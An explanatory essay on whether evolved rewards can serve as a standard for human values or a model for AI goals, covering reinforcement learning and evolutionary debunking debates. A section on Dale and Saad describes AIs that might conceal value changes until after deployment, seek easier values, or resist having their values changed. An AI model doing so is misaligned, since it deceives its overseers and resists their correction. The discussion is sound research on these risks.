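# Evolved rewards as a standard for human values and a model for AI objectives

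## What evolved rewards are, and what it would mean to use them as a standard

An evolved reward is anything an animal is innately disposed to find reinforcing, meaning that the animal tends to repeat behaviour that brings it. Food is an example when the animal is hungry. In people, evolved rewards also include sex, relief from pain, the satisfaction of curiosity and, on many accounts, the approval of others. These dispositions evolved because ancestors who had them left more descendants than those who lacked them.

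Philosophers ask whether a liking that spread because it helped our ancestors reproduce has any authority over how people should live now. Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have to decide what their systems should pursue. Human motivation is an obvious place to look, both to learn what people need and to find a design that has, at least sometimes, produced creatures that care about one another.

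### Learning from reward

Both discussions borrow their vocabulary from reinforcement learning, a branch of computer science that took its name and some of its ideas from psychology. The *Introduction* to Sutton and Barto's textbook describes reinforcement learning as learning what to do so as to maximise a numerical reward. The learner, or agent, gets no instructions. It acts, receives a number, and gradually shifts towards actions that bring the highest total over the long run. The reward function is the rule that assigns the numbers.

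That rule may be a single line of code and still determine most of the result. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, gives the example of AlphaZero, a program that taught itself board games. An agent of this kind that gets +1 for a win and −1 for a loss becomes very good at winning. If the signs are swapped, it becomes very good at losing, which in Othello is effectively a different game.

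Rewards often arrive long after the acts that earned them, so the agent also learns a value for each situation, an estimate of all the reward still to come from there. A chess position can have a high value before the game is won because wins tend to follow it. Sutton and Barto call rewards primary and values secondary because values are predictions of reward, but the agent uses values to choose its actions.

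A common way to learn them, temporal-difference learning, corrects each estimate by the one that follows it. At every step the agent computes an error,

δ = r + V(next) − V(now),

where r is the current reward and V the estimated value, and then moves V(now) by a small fraction of δ. Dayan (2022), in *"Liking" as an early and editable draft of long-run affective value*, works through a case with food. An animal in a certain place has a 30 per cent chance of finding a morsel, and its gut registers a benefit of 1 some ten steps after the first bite. The place starts with a value of zero. At first the only error comes at digestion. Over many trials the estimates rise at earlier and earlier steps, until the place itself has a value of about 0.3. Bursts of activity in at least some dopamine neurons of the midbrain match δ, which is one reason why neuroscientists apply the theory to animals at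 all.

### Innate rewards and learned preferences

An engineer writes the reward function of an AI system. Researchers ultimately look to evolution for the source of an animal's reward function, as Hamidi and Deacon (2025) note in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010) explain that rewards in reinforcement learning theory correspond to an animal's primary rewards, which work through inherited circuitry, and that learned values correspond to secondary rewards, which become rewarding because they predict primary ones.

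The taste for sugar is partly innate and partly learned. Newborn babies suck and make pleased faces when they taste something sweet, according to research reviewed in *Genetic and Environmental Influences on Sweet Taste Liking and Related Traits* (Armitage, Iatridi and colleagues, 2025). People need some experience of ice cream to like it, so the philosopher Patrick Butlin, in *AI Alignment and Human Reward*, counts it with books, sports and particular friendships among the things that people must learn to value. He counts food, sex and some kinds of social contact among the innate rewards.

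Grove, Hakimi and colleagues (2025), in *A lateralized pathway for associating nutrients with flavors*, studied how mice learn to prefer a flavour. The mice could lick two differently flavoured liquids. Licking one sent glucose into the stomach through a tube, and licking the other sent water, so the mice never tasted the glucose. After six days, their preference for the glucose-paired flavour had risen from 35 to 81 per cent. When the researchers silenced dopamine neurons in the midbrain during training, the preference rose only from 48 to 53 per cent. The flavour got its appeal from a nutrient that the mice were already built to find rewarding.

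What people learn to like depends heavily on where they live, though *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) adds that innate rewards still strongly constrain it. Innate rewards also go beyond bodily needs. Singh and colleagues recount that hungry rats will sometimes explore an unfamiliar space before they eat, and that monkeys will press a bar for the chance to look out of a window. If exploration were appealing only because animals had learned to associate it with food, the appeal would fade once exploring stopped leading to food. It does not fade, and infants explore too soon after birth to have learned the association, so curiosity looks like a primary reward.

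The word "reward" is ambiguous. Psychologists usually mean the object or event, such as a spoonful of sugar. In the mathematical theory, it means the signal that drives learning, which in an animal arises inside the head when sugar reaches the tongue or gut. The difference matters because a life of electrical brain stimulation would score highly on a standard based on the signal. Butlin counts this among the reasons for pessimism about using reward as a standard.

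Researchers dispute how well the theory fits people. Byrnes, who believes that the human brain has a reward function, calls the claim controversial and thinks that much of the disagreement is over how broadly to define reinforcement learning. People also seem to learn values through several systems at once, and Butlin observes that if those systems use different reward functions, nobody has just one. Hamidi and Deacon object to representing reward as a single number. Temperature and acidity have lethal limits, so a drive to regulate them is more like a condition to satisfy than a quantity to maximise. Their example is the goal of gathering food while keeping risk low enough to survive. The best policy for such a goal may be to choose at random whether to forage, doing so half the time, whereas an agent that maximises one reward on average never needs to randomise. So no single reward can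 capture the goal. "The evolved reward function" is best read as shorthand for what may be several drives.

### Fitness, reward and values

Fitness is an organism's expected reproductive success. Animals do not perceive it. They perceive things like sweetness, warmth or a rival's glare, and selection has attached rewards to those perceptions where doing so increased fitness. Which perceptions are rewarding differs between species according to what their ancestors ate. Cats are indifferent to sugar because one of their sweet-receptor genes no longer works, as Li, Li and colleagues (2005) showed in *Pseudogenization of a Sweet-Receptor Gene Accounts for Cats' Indifference toward Sugar*. Several other strict meat-eaters lost the same gene independently, according to *Functional Analyses of Bitter Taste Receptors in Domestic Cats*. The ancestors of hummingbirds had also lost it, but hummingbirds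 evolved to detect nectar with a receptor for amino acids.

Sweetness was a good guide to food for human ancestors, who were often short of energy, but it is a worse one where sugar is cheap. Armitage and colleagues report that in the UK only 9 per cent of children and 19 per cent of adults meet the recommendation on free sugars. *Burdens of type 2 diabetes and cardiovascular disease attributable to sugar-sweetened beverages* (Lara-Castor and colleagues, 2025) attributes 2.2 million new cases of type 2 diabetes in 2020 to sugary drinks, close to a tenth of the world total, along with 1.2 million new cases of cardiovascular disease. These figures are stronger evidence that sweetness no longer leads people to good nutrition than that it lowers their fitness, because a disease that begins after someone has raised a family may not reduce the number of descendants they have.

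A person's values are what they care about and would endorse on reflection, and these can differ from both fitness and reward. For example, a woman who loves sweet drinks might give them up because she wants to be hiking at seventy, and she might also decide not to have children. Giving up the drinks goes against her evolved taste, and not having children lowers her fitness, but both choices are consistent with her values.

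Byrnes's *Reward Function Design* (2025) describes a sharper conflict. Many people refuse a highly addictive drug because they foresee the addiction, and some alcoholics take disulfiram, a medicine that makes drinking unpleasant. In Byrnes's terms, the reward function would score the drug as good, but the learned value function scores it as bad, and the person acts on the learned score. "Value" in the technical sense and "values" in the ordinary sense overlap here but are not the same. A learned estimate can be an unthinking response, such as a craving at the smell of a bakery, whereas a considered value is one that a person still holds after some thought. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, similarly distinguishes basic evaluative tendencies, such as the pull a bird may feel towards feeding its young, from full judgements, which need language and which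 a person can question. She thinks the tendencies were largely heritable, but she attributes differences between people's full judgements mostly to culture, upbringing and other non-genetic causes.

### Executing adaptations

A taste can outlast its usefulness because of how selection works. John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, two founders of evolutionary psychology, wrote in 1992 that organisms are best thought of as "adaptation-executers" rather than "fitness-maximizers". In the passage, quoted in LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors*, they explain that selection cannot "see" an individual in a particular situation and tailor its behaviour to it. Selection only changes how common genes are, over generations, according to how their past carriers fared. Each animal inherits a mechanism that responds to certain cues and keeps responding even when those cues no longer indicate what they once did.

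Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, took up the phrase in *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers* (2007) and used taste buds as the main example. If taste buds served fitness directly, people with too many calories and too few micronutrients would start to find lettuce delicious. Someone deliberately trying to spread their genes would eat a cookie only if they were starving. Yudkowsky himself likes the taste of chocolate, wishes it did less harm, and would accept a redesign of either the chocolate or his own biochemistry, so his attitude follows neither the taste nor the genes.

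Animals can still behave flexibly, as the mice in the flavour experiment did when they adjusted to a food that no mouse had met before. People also reasonably say that a chess program is trying to win, even though it only executes instructions. The distinction concerns what the mechanism responds to, and even a sophisticated mechanism responds to a stand-in. On Dayan's account, sweetness provides the brain's quick first estimate of a food's worth, which slower signals from the gut later correct. But the gut also relies on detectors. Grove and colleagues found that a glucose-like compound that the body cannot burn for energy triggered dopamine release in the part of the amygdala where flavour learning happens. Fructose, which does contain calories, did not trigger this release, because it does not activate the relevant sensor.

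### Standard, target and template

Using evolved rewards as the standard for values means holding that a thing is good for people to the extent that their evolved reward function rewards it. By that standard, the woman who gave up sweet drinks has made a mistake, unless hiking at seventy brings her more total reward than the drinks would have. A weaker claim is that reward is evidence about what is good, as pain is evidence of injury to a doctor. Another is that reflection starts from reward and may revise it. An objection to the strong claim may not apply to the weaker ones.

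Whether evolved rewards are a good model for AI is a separate question. Using them as a model could mean building an AI that promotes whatever rewards people, or building one that has drives like ours.

It is possible to accept either proposal and reject the other. A meal-planning system might learn which dishes a household finds most rewarding and supply them, with no hunger or sympathy of its own. It would use evolved rewards as a target but not as a template. Another AI might use them only as a template, with a drive modelled on parental care. Parental care is an evolved drive, and it leads parents to ration sweets. The AI could likewise help someone to keep off sugar because it cared how that person's life went, even if the person craved it. Someone who thinks evolved rewards are a poor guide to living well may therefore still want an AI to have sympathy. Even people who think them an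 excellent guide may be wary of a powerful machine with human drives, since those include jealousy and the wish for status.

Dale and Saad (2024) separate the issues in much the same way in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*. They discuss which values an AI's behaviour should conform to and leave aside which values it should hold internally.

The philosopher Richard Joyce argues that the evolutionary explanation of moral judgements leaves them unjustified. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argue that it undermines self-interested values but not impartial benevolence. Street holds that value depends on people's attitudes, and that the evolutionary explanation undermines moral realism, the view that some things are good or bad independently of anyone's attitudes. Yudkowsky argues in *No Universally Compelling Arguments* (2008) that no argument could persuade every possible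 mind, so people have to reason from what they already care about.

Positions on AI differ over whether to treat evolved rewards as a target or a template. Butlin considers human reward functions as a target and finds reasons for both hope and doubt. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) opposes the common practice of equating human values with preferences, including when preferences are called "reward" or "utility". Singh and colleagues use simulations to study which reward function would best serve a given learner's fitness, and take no side on ethics. Byrnes wants to find out how human social drives produce compassion and use the answer as a starting point for AI reward functions. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, wants developers to build a lasting concern for people into AI, as EconoTimes reported in *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future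 AI Must Protect People* (2026).

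## Arguments that an evolutionary origin discredits a value

The simplest objection to using evolved rewards as a standard is that selection can favour a motive that isn't good. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume complained that writers on morals move from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be without explaining the step. An example is the argument that parents ought to put their own children first because selection favoured parents who did. To be valid, the argument needs a premise such as "people ought to do whatever selection favoured", which few people would accept once they saw what it implies. Male lions, for instance, often kill cubs fathered by another male. If men had evolved the same inclination, the fact that it helped them reproduce would not justify it.

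In *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore used the name "naturalistic fallacy" for attempts to define goodness as a natural property, and one of his targets was Herbert Spencer's evolutionary ethics. If "good" simply meant "favoured by evolution", asking whether something evolution favoured is good would be as pointless as asking whether a bachelor is unmarried. But people can sensibly ask the first question. This argument concerns the meaning of "good", however. Chemists discovered that water is H2O even though "water" does not mean "H2O", and the philosophers whom Street calls value naturalists think that goodness could be identical with a natural property in the same way. A defender of evolved rewards could adopt this view, but would then need a reason to think that goodness is the property of being rewarding, and the history of selection does not provide one.

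Hume's point means that even if selection gave people their love for their children, it does not follow that the love is good or that it is bad. The point does not rule out moral conclusions that also rest on a moral premise. In the LessWrong discussion *Grounding value learning in evolutionary psychology*, one participant writes that human values are "not some mysterious philosophical problem" but a matter of evolutionary psychology, which researchers can study by ordinary methods. Such research may be a good way to find out what people value, but whether an AI should promote what they value is a moral question. An answer might start from the premise that people's interests matter.

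### The belief pill

Evolutionary debunking arguments are more ambitious. Their proponents hold that the evolutionary origin of a value can be a positive reason to doubt it.

Richard Joyce illustrates the reasoning with a pill that causes a belief. In Dale and Saad's version, a man believes that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discovers that someone once gave him a pill designed to make him believe it. The discovery removes his justification for the belief, because the pill would have produced it wherever baobabs grew. But it is not evidence that the belief is false, and one species of baobab does in fact grow wild in north-western Australia. Epistemologists call this kind of discovery an undercutting defeater.

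The evolutionary version has two premises:

1. Natural selection strongly shaped a certain value (the causal premise).
2. Natural selection does not track the truth about what is valuable (the epistemic premise).

These arguments conclude that a value is unjustified, but the premise that evolution produced it is not enough to show this. Vavova points out in *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking* that selection also shaped human eyes and ears, and nobody distrusts their eyesight for that reason. Ancestors who saw a leopard when there was one lived longer than those who did not, so selection favoured accurate eyes. The debunker has to show that values have no comparable link to the truth. Joyce argues that moral judgement comes from an innate capacity that evolved because it helped people to cooperate. It would have helped them whether or not any moral claim was true, so a complete explanation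 of people's moral beliefs need not mention moral facts.

The man who took the pill can easily fix his problem by asking a botanist, but it is much less clear whom people could ask about their values.

### Street's dilemma

Street's 2006 argument, which she calls a Darwinian dilemma, begins with evidence for the causal premise. She lists judgements common to many cultures, such as that people owe more to their own children than to strangers and that they should return favours. She then reverses each one. For example, a creature that saw kinship as a reason to harm someone would leave few descendants, and people rarely judge that way. Our close relatives show similar tendencies, as chimpanzees seem inclined to help those who have groomed them or shared food with them. Street suggests that if humans had evolved more like social insects, they might care intensely about the community and hardly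 at all about their own survival, and their considered morality would be different too. She calls the details of her evolutionary account speculative.

Street asks moral realists whether the pressures of selection bear any relation to the attitude-independent truths they believe in.

If there is no relation, relying on evolved judgements is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. It would get there only by luck, and most of what people believe about value is probably false. A realist may answer that people can correct their judgements by reasoning. Street agrees that reflection has changed values a great deal. But people can test an evaluative judgement only against other evaluative judgements, together with the facts. If selection contaminated all the judgements with which reflection began, it also contaminated the ones used to test them.

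If the evolutionary pressures on our values are related to evaluative truth, the obvious explanation is that ancestors who could recognise evaluative truths had more descendants. Street calls this the tracking account and treats it as a scientific hypothesis. On the rival "adaptive link" account, a judgement is useful because it connects a situation with a helpful response, much as a reflex pulls a hand away from a hot surface. Ancestors who judged that they should look after their children did so, and therefore left more descendants, whether or not the judgement was true.

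Street thinks the adaptive link account is clearly better than the tracking account. It is simpler because it doesn't require independent evaluative truths. Its mechanism is also clearer, since a truth about value cannot harm an animal that fails to notice it, as a fire can. It also explains prejudice better. People tend to treat outsiders worse than their own group, perhaps because their ancestors gained by helping relatives and those likely to return a favour. The tracking account could explain this tendency in the same way as other evaluative tendencies only if outsiders really deserved worse treatment.

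So the realist must accept either scepticism about values or a poor scientific explanation of them. Street concludes that realism is false. She keeps ordinary values by holding that what is valuable depends on people's own attitudes. Her argument therefore threatens evolved rewards only when someone makes the realist claim that what evolution made rewarding is good regardless of anyone's attitudes.

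She also notes that any thorough causal explanation of people's values, Darwinian or not, would raise the same problem if it left out evaluative truths. Hopster (2018), in *Evolutionary arguments against moral realism*, argues that the biology still matters, because both Street's argument and a related one by the philosopher Michael Ruse rely on substantive claims about how moral judgements evolved. If those claims are wrong, the arguments are weaker.

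### Pain

Relief from pain may have the strongest claim of any evolved reward to be a standard for human values. Selection easily explains why injuries hurt, but that explanation does not make a toothache seem any less bad. Realists often say that pain is bad by its nature. If they are right, selection could have made people aware of an evaluative truth simply by making injuries painful.

Street replies with a second dilemma, about whether disliking a sensation is part of what makes it a pain. If it is not, a person could be in pain and enjoy it. Street imagines a patient with a broken leg who takes a miracle drug and comes to like the sensation. The patient still has good reason to let the leg heal, because they want to walk, but it is hard to believe that the sensation itself gives them a reason to end it. Natural selection also explains why people think such sensations are bad, since creatures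 that enjoyed the feeling of breaking bones would have had few descendants.

Some patients say after certain drugs or operations that they have the same sensation as before but that it no longer bothers them. If pain by definition includes dislike of the sensation, these patients are no longer in pain. Street can then agree that pain is bad, but its badness depends on the sufferer's attitude, which rules out realism about pain as she defines realism.

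Skarsaune objects in *Darwin and Moral Realism* (2011) that Street conflates four states: disliking a sensation, feeling an urge to end it, believing that one has a reason to end it, and believing that it is bad. The two beliefs cannot be necessary for pain, because animals without concepts can suffer. Dislike plausibly is necessary, but realists such as Derek Parfit and Thomas Nagel never claimed that pain would be bad for someone who did not mind it. They claim that its badness does not depend on anyone's judgement, so someone in agony who judges that the agony is not bad is mistaken. This seems a fair account of Parfit and Nagel, and it makes part of the dispute a question of what to call realism.

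Skarsaune then offers realists a relation between selection and value that involves no tracking. His argument assumes that pleasure is usually good, and pain usually bad, for the person who has it. Ancestors who enjoyed nourishing food, sex, social standing and the welfare of their children pursued these things harder and left more descendants. People came to think such things good largely because they enjoy them. If the assumption holds, then whenever selection made something pleasant, it also made that thing good and led people to believe that it was. The beliefs match the facts about value, although no ancestor had to detect those facts. Skarsaune calls this a pre-established harmony, a phrase he takes from David Enoch, who had argued similarly from the assumption that survival is good.

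If the assumption is false, Skarsaune says, a great many evaluative beliefs are false anyway, including the belief that a headache is a reason to take an aspirin. A realist who admits this concedes only what was already true.

The harmony covers only values that people acquired through pleasure and pain. Skarsaune thinks that other evolved tendencies have a weaker influence on belief. For example, Christian ethics rejects returning ill for ill, and Nietzsche rejected the admiration of altruism. Skarsaune grants that the question is partly empirical and that his argument here is not conclusive.

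If Skarsaune is right, much of what evolution made rewarding is good for the people who enjoy it. But it is good because it is pleasant, so his argument does not support rewards that keep people coming back without giving them any pleasure. He also does not claim that pleasure is the only good, so he can agree with someone who would refuse Robert Nozick's experience machine, which supplies pleasant illusions for life.

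### Discrediting some values and sparing others

Some philosophers use debunking selectively, to decide between values. The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick thought it rational both to pursue one's own interest and to promote everyone's, and he could not say which should take priority when the two conflict. De Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, appeal to evolution to settle the conflict in favour of impartiality. Selection easily explains why people care most about themselves and their relatives, but not why they would believe that a stranger's well-being matters as much as their own. On their account, people reached that belief by reasoning. The ability to reason evolved because it solved practical problems, but it also allowed people to discover truths that were of no use for survival.

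Other philosophers have used the same kind of argument against retribution, and against the belief that humans matter more than other animals. Joshua Greene uses one to defend consequentialism, which judges acts by their results, over moral rules that forbid some acts whatever the results. This matters to utilitarians because a standard objection to their theory is that it would permit pushing a large man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley that is about to kill five people. If the intuition that this is wrong is only a product of selection, the objection loses its force.

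Aubé Beaudoin (2015), in *La réponse naturelle*, places de Lazari-Radek and Singer among those who deny any relation between selection and moral truth, and judges their solution inadequate. Street had already considered the idea that moral insight is a by-product of some other ability. People can do astrophysics, which was no use to their ancestors, because it extends simpler abilities for modelling their surroundings, and those abilities were useful. Street asks what simpler ability to grasp moral truths could have been the basis for moral insight, and why selection would have favoured it.

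It is also doubtful that the argument separates egoism from benevolence. Selection should favour people who care about their kin as well as themselves, rather than pure egoists, who would neglect a child whenever that was convenient. Egoists can therefore say that selection would not have produced their principle either, and that they reached it by reasoning.

Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, raises two more general difficulties. First, debunkers assume, often without saying so, that there are objective truths about value for evolution to have missed. This assumption matters because in a domain like etiquette, where people's attitudes settle what counts as polite, explaining how they came by those attitudes does not show that they are wrong about politeness. Second, someone who rejects partiality because selection produced it will have trouble keeping the many other values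 that selection also influenced. Kahane concludes that if such arguments work at all, they lead to a radical revision of people's values, well beyond the few that their users want to discard.

In *Evolution and Impartiality* (2014), Kahane applied the point to de Lazari-Radek and Singer. As Jaquet summarises the objection in *Evolution and utilitarianism* (2018), the principle that everyone's well-being matters equally has little content without an account of well-being. The natural way to supply one is to say that suffering is bad. But selection explains people's aversion to suffering at least as well as it explains parental love. Either de Lazari-Radek and Singer must give up the conviction that suffering is bad, or it can be defended, in which case, Kahane argues, their argument against partiality fails.

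The first half of this is hard to answer, since a utilitarian who has no view about suffering can recommend very little. The second half is less secure. Skarsaune's argument might protect the belief that suffering is bad, because it depends on what pain is like for the person who feels it, and it does not obviously extend to a special duty towards one's own children. A utilitarian who relied on it would still have to accept his starting assumption about pleasure and pain.

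### Other realist replies

Some realists dispute the causal premise. *Human altruism, evolution and moral philosophy* compares moral beliefs with mathematical ones. A mathematician believes a theorem because she has followed the proof, and an explanation that mentioned only her genes and upbringing would miss this. If people sometimes hold moral beliefs because they have recognised good reasons for them, a purely evolutionary and cultural explanation is incomplete in the same way. Debunkers therefore cannot simply assume that their explanation is complete. But the comparison does not establish that people do recognise moral reasons, and Street would deny that they recognise any that are independent of their attitudes.

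Another realist, T. M. Scanlon, holds that truths about reasons belong to their own domain, with its own standards. On this view, a realist doesn't have to explain how evolution led our judgments to track those truths. A critic can still ask why evolution should have produced only one possible faculty of reason, when it could presumably have produced creatures that thought about reasons differently.

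Realists also ask what they may assume when they answer the challenge. If they may assume nothing about morality, it is hard to see how anyone could show that evolution led people astray, because that requires some idea of what is morally true. If they may use their moral beliefs, they can point out that selection made people care for their children and that caring for children is good. To a debunker, this looks like the man with the pill checking his belief about baobabs against that same belief. The realist can respond that people also cannot check their senses without using them, and that it is still reasonable to trust the senses.

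The outcome matters for AI because, if realism is true, human values may be open to correction. *Against Coercion* (2026) describes a "natural alignment" in which an AI discovers objective moral truths for itself, and compares this to proving a theorem, where it does not matter whether the prover is a human or a machine. Such an AI would depart from its designers' values only where those values were mistaken. If Street is right, there are no such truths to discover.

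### Debunking and the choice of an AI's values

In a 2024 study, Dale and Saad examine what these arguments would mean for aligning AI, a question they say the alignment literature had not discussed. Saad's publication page, *Research by Theme*, lists the study as a working paper.

Dale and Saad sort the possible targets for an AI's behaviour into overlapping kinds. Psychological targets include what people want, or what they would want if they were fully informed. Procedural targets are the results of a procedure such as a referendum. Normative targets can be direct, such as benefiting all sentient beings, or indirect, such as "whatever the true moral theory endorses". An AI that promoted whatever human reward functions favour would have a psychological target. Psychological targets appeal to engineers because social scientists know how to measure preferences and machines can learn them.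 But some people are sadists, and Dale and Saad think aligning AI with human preferences could as easily cause a catastrophe as prevent one.

A sweeping debunking argument might conclude that all human values are products of evolution and mistaken beyond repair. If so, nobody could name the right target for an AI, or even state the problem of reaching it. Telling the AI to follow the true moral theory would not help, because choosing that instruction is itself a value judgement. Dale and Saad consider such arguments the least plausible, since it may be more reasonable to reject the argument than to give up so many beliefs at once. Narrower arguments often leave room to correct a value, or suggest an error small enough to tolerate.

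Dale and Saad doubt that we can fully solve this problem by holding, with Street, that value depends on attitudes. Suppose moral truth is whatever people would accept after fully informed reflection, and someone believes that wasting food is always wrong. If certain evolutionary facts would lead people to reject that belief after such reflection, then evidence for those facts is evidence against the belief.

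A debunking argument would usually only make people less confident in a value, and they would still have to decide what to do. They could act on the moral theory they find most credible, in which case debunking would change the target they give an AI only if it made a different theory the most credible. Alternatively, they could weight what is at stake under each theory by how credible they find the theory, so that even a modest loss of confidence could change the decision. The second approach requires a way to compare amounts of value between theories, and philosophers do not agree on one.

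Even if there is a right target, debunking would constrain it, whatever kind it is. If people want an AI to take account of where their values came from, an AI that follows their preferences has to do so. In a vote or other procedure, debunking might affect whose preferences count. Dale and Saad imagine people who exclude the preferences of digital minds only because of the kinds of partner their ancestors could cooperate with, in which case the exclusion would lose its justification. With a direct normative target, designers might drop a debunked value or give it less weight, and might also have to take seriously a moral view they had dismissed.

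Debunking arguments also pose technical difficulties, since an AI that can follow one may change its values in response. Designers could try to remove the premises from its training data, but these are scattered throughout writing on biology and knowledge, and removing them would probably damage the AI's understanding of other subjects. A capable system might also notice the gap and infer that its designers had suppressed a good argument. If designers merely leave debunking arguments out of training, the AI will encounter them after deployment, when a change of values is more dangerous.

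Training an AI to accept every debunking argument would quickly leave it with the wrong values, but training it to accept only some is also risky. An AI that learned to discount prejudice against other species because it arises from tribal feeling might go on to discount people's attachment to friends and family for the same reason. It might also conceal a change of values until after deployment, or even look for arguments that would give it values that are easier to satisfy. An AI that had learned to care where values come from would notice that humans, who are themselves products of selection, chose its values.

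Dale and Saad conclude that AIs should err on the side of changing their values too little, because a wrong response to debunking could make a safe AI dangerous, while a correct one would not make a dangerous AI safe. They doubt that the usual training methods would produce correct responses. An AI could imitate people, infer their values from their behaviour, or learn from human ratings of its answers, but these methods all need many good examples, and experts on debunking disagree. Another method splits a hard problem into small tasks for copies of the same AI. This might work for checking an argument's validity, but the difficult questions about debunking are too interdependent to split up. Dale and Saad would rather train AIs to ask a human before any high-stakes action, although they warn that an AI with almost any values has some reason to resist having them changed.

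Dale and Saad's own proposal is a parliament of AIs with different outlooks. The members vote, only the parliament as a whole can act, and it acts only when agreement is high. They hope that an argument that persuades one member will fail to persuade another, so that most mistakes are failures to act, which people can correct later. As an example, they suggest taking three copies of GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023, and training one to respond as a utilitarian, one as a believer in strict moral duties and one as a defender of common-sense morality. Experimenters would give all three fabricated evidence that people think early death is bad for evolutionary reasons unconnected with any moral truth. The three would then vote on whether to kill a human in exchange for a slightly larger budget, without knowing that the human is hypothetical. A single vote against would prevent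 the killing.

Dale and Saad describe this test but do not report running it. Its success would depend on the members making different mistakes, and three copies of one model may be more alike than their assigned philosophies suggest. Dale and Saad worry about groupthink and collusion, and propose human vetoes and separate voting as possible safeguards. They also accept that a parliament suits some situations badly, such as on a motorway, where doing nothing can be as dangerous as doing the wrong thing.

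A member of this parliament who voted to kill would have misunderstood debunking. Even if the evidence were genuine, it would at most remove a justification for thinking that early death is bad, without giving any reason to think that early death is good or that a larger budget is worth a life. Similarly, the man who learns about the pill has lost his reason for believing that baobabs are native to Australia, but he still has to find out where they grow.

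## Arguments that evolved motivation is the only available starting point

Anyone who doubts an evolved value has to judge it by some standard. A father who rejects his tendency to favour his own children because selection produced it probably thinks that fairness matters, or that he should not hold beliefs he can't justify. But selection presumably helped shape these convictions too. If an evolutionary origin is enough to disqualify a value, it also disqualifies the values that led him to doubt the tendency.

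He may have learned about fairness from his parents and from books, but those lessons affect only a child who already cares about something, such as pleasing a parent or not being cheated. Any standard people use to criticise their evolved motives seems either to have come from evolution or to have grown out of something that did. On this view, nobody can assess human motivation from outside it, so people have to begin from the motives they have.

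### Why a mind cannot start from nothing

Two of Yudkowsky's 2008 essays extend the argument from people to all possible minds. In *No Universally Compelling Arguments*, he imagines a machine that accepts some persuasive argument and signals this when one of its transistors outputs +3 volts. An engineer could build a nearly identical machine with a trapdoor under that transistor. When the transistor is about to output +3 volts, a little grey man climbs out and sets it to −3 volts, so this machine rejects the argument, however good it is. No law of physics forbids such a machine, so whether an argument persuades depends partly on the mind that hears it.

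Yudkowsky argues that if you take away everything a mind starts with, you are left with a rock, so we can't avoid the problem by asking what a thinker with no assumptions would conclude, as some people hope to. Learning from evidence also requires initial beliefs. Suppose someone draws four red balls and one white one from a barrel. By a standard rule of Laplace's, the chance that the next ball is red is 5/7. Someone who began with a different belief about the barrel could follow the laws of probability just as strictly and arrive at 2/7. That belief may be less reasonable, but a person with no initial belief about the barrel could not have reached any figure.

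*Created Already In Motion* makes a similar point about acting. It starts from a dialogue by Lewis Carroll, in which a tortoise accepts the premises of a simple proof but not the conclusion. Achilles asks the tortoise to accept a further premise, that if the others are true then the conclusion is true. The tortoise agrees but still does not draw the conclusion. Adding more premises does not help, because the tortoise still has to make the inference.

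Yudkowsky invents the word "fuzzle" and imagines a mind that believes there is a toddler on a railway track and that pulling the toddler off is fuzzle. The mind will not act unless something in it already turns beliefs about what is fuzzle into action. Teaching it that doing fuzzle things is fuzzle would not help.

These essays show that a mind needs some dispositions before any argument can move it. This undermines the hope that any sufficiently intelligent AI, whatever its design, would reason its way to morality. An AI trained on human writing might still respond to moral arguments, but it would already have some dispositions from that training. The essays don't show that the starting dispositions must be human or evolved, or that human ones are good. They also don't refute moral realism. The machine with the trapdoor could also reject a proof that there are infinitely many primes, and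 mathematicians would not take that as a reason to doubt the proof.

### Constructivism

Street, whose Darwinian dilemma led her to reject realism, sketches a theory of value that begins from people's own attitudes, though she does not defend it in detail. On this view, called constructivism, a person has a reason to do something if, in reflective equilibrium, they would judge that they had one. Reflective equilibrium is John Rawls's name for the state in which a person's judgements about particular cases fit with their general principles and with the facts. To approach it, a person repeatedly looks for conflicts among these and revises whichever they find less convincing.

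On Street's account, nothing was valuable before there was life. Then creatures began to value things, because those that valued certain things tended to survive. She thinks, for example, that selection led people to judge that breaking a bone is bad, and that it is bad because this judgement holds up when people compare it with everything else they care about. People can be wrong about what is valuable for them, because a judgement can fail that test.

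A critic might say that Street must have used her own evolved values to arrive at this theory. Street replies that an alien with completely different values could reach the same theory. If she is right, there is a neutral standpoint on what value is, but not on which things are valuable.

### From a starting point to a standard

Even if people have to start from evolved motives, it does not follow that those motives are the standard for judging values. People first judged heat by touch, and they trusted early thermometers partly because the readings rose when things felt hotter. But if a metal railing feels colder than the wooden bench beside it, and a thermometer gives the same reading for both, people now believe the thermometer. A reader of *Created Already In Motion* similarly objected that having to start somewhere does not mean you are starting in the right place.

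The Austrian philosopher Otto Neurath compared people revising their beliefs to sailors rebuilding their ship at sea. Without a dry dock, the sailors must stand on some planks while they replace others, so they may eventually replace every plank, but not all at once. Applied to values, the comparison means that people can criticize any evolved motive, but only by relying on other motives.

Revising beliefs or values gradually from within also requires that enough of the initial ones be sound. In science, enough of them probably are, since natural selection favoured accurate senses. A moral realist needs a comparable reason to trust the values from which reflection starts, but a constructivist doesn't, because constructivism holds that there is no further truth about value that those starting values could have missed.

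For a realist, the standard is whatever is really good, and for a constructivist, it is whatever would survive reflection on all of a person's attitudes, including learned ones. Neither theory makes the evolved reward function the standard. The woman who gave up sweet drinks so that she could still hike at seventy may be right on either view, even if her brain never stops rewarding sugar.

The argument about starting points shows that nobody can reject every evolved motive at once, but not which motives to keep.

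### How reflection can overturn a motive

Suppose a river floods two villages, and a man in one of them has to share out the blankets. He believes that people from the other village have a weaker claim to the blankets simply because they are outsiders. Street uses a belief like this as an example of one that constructivists can call mistaken, provided the man would give it up in reflective equilibrium.

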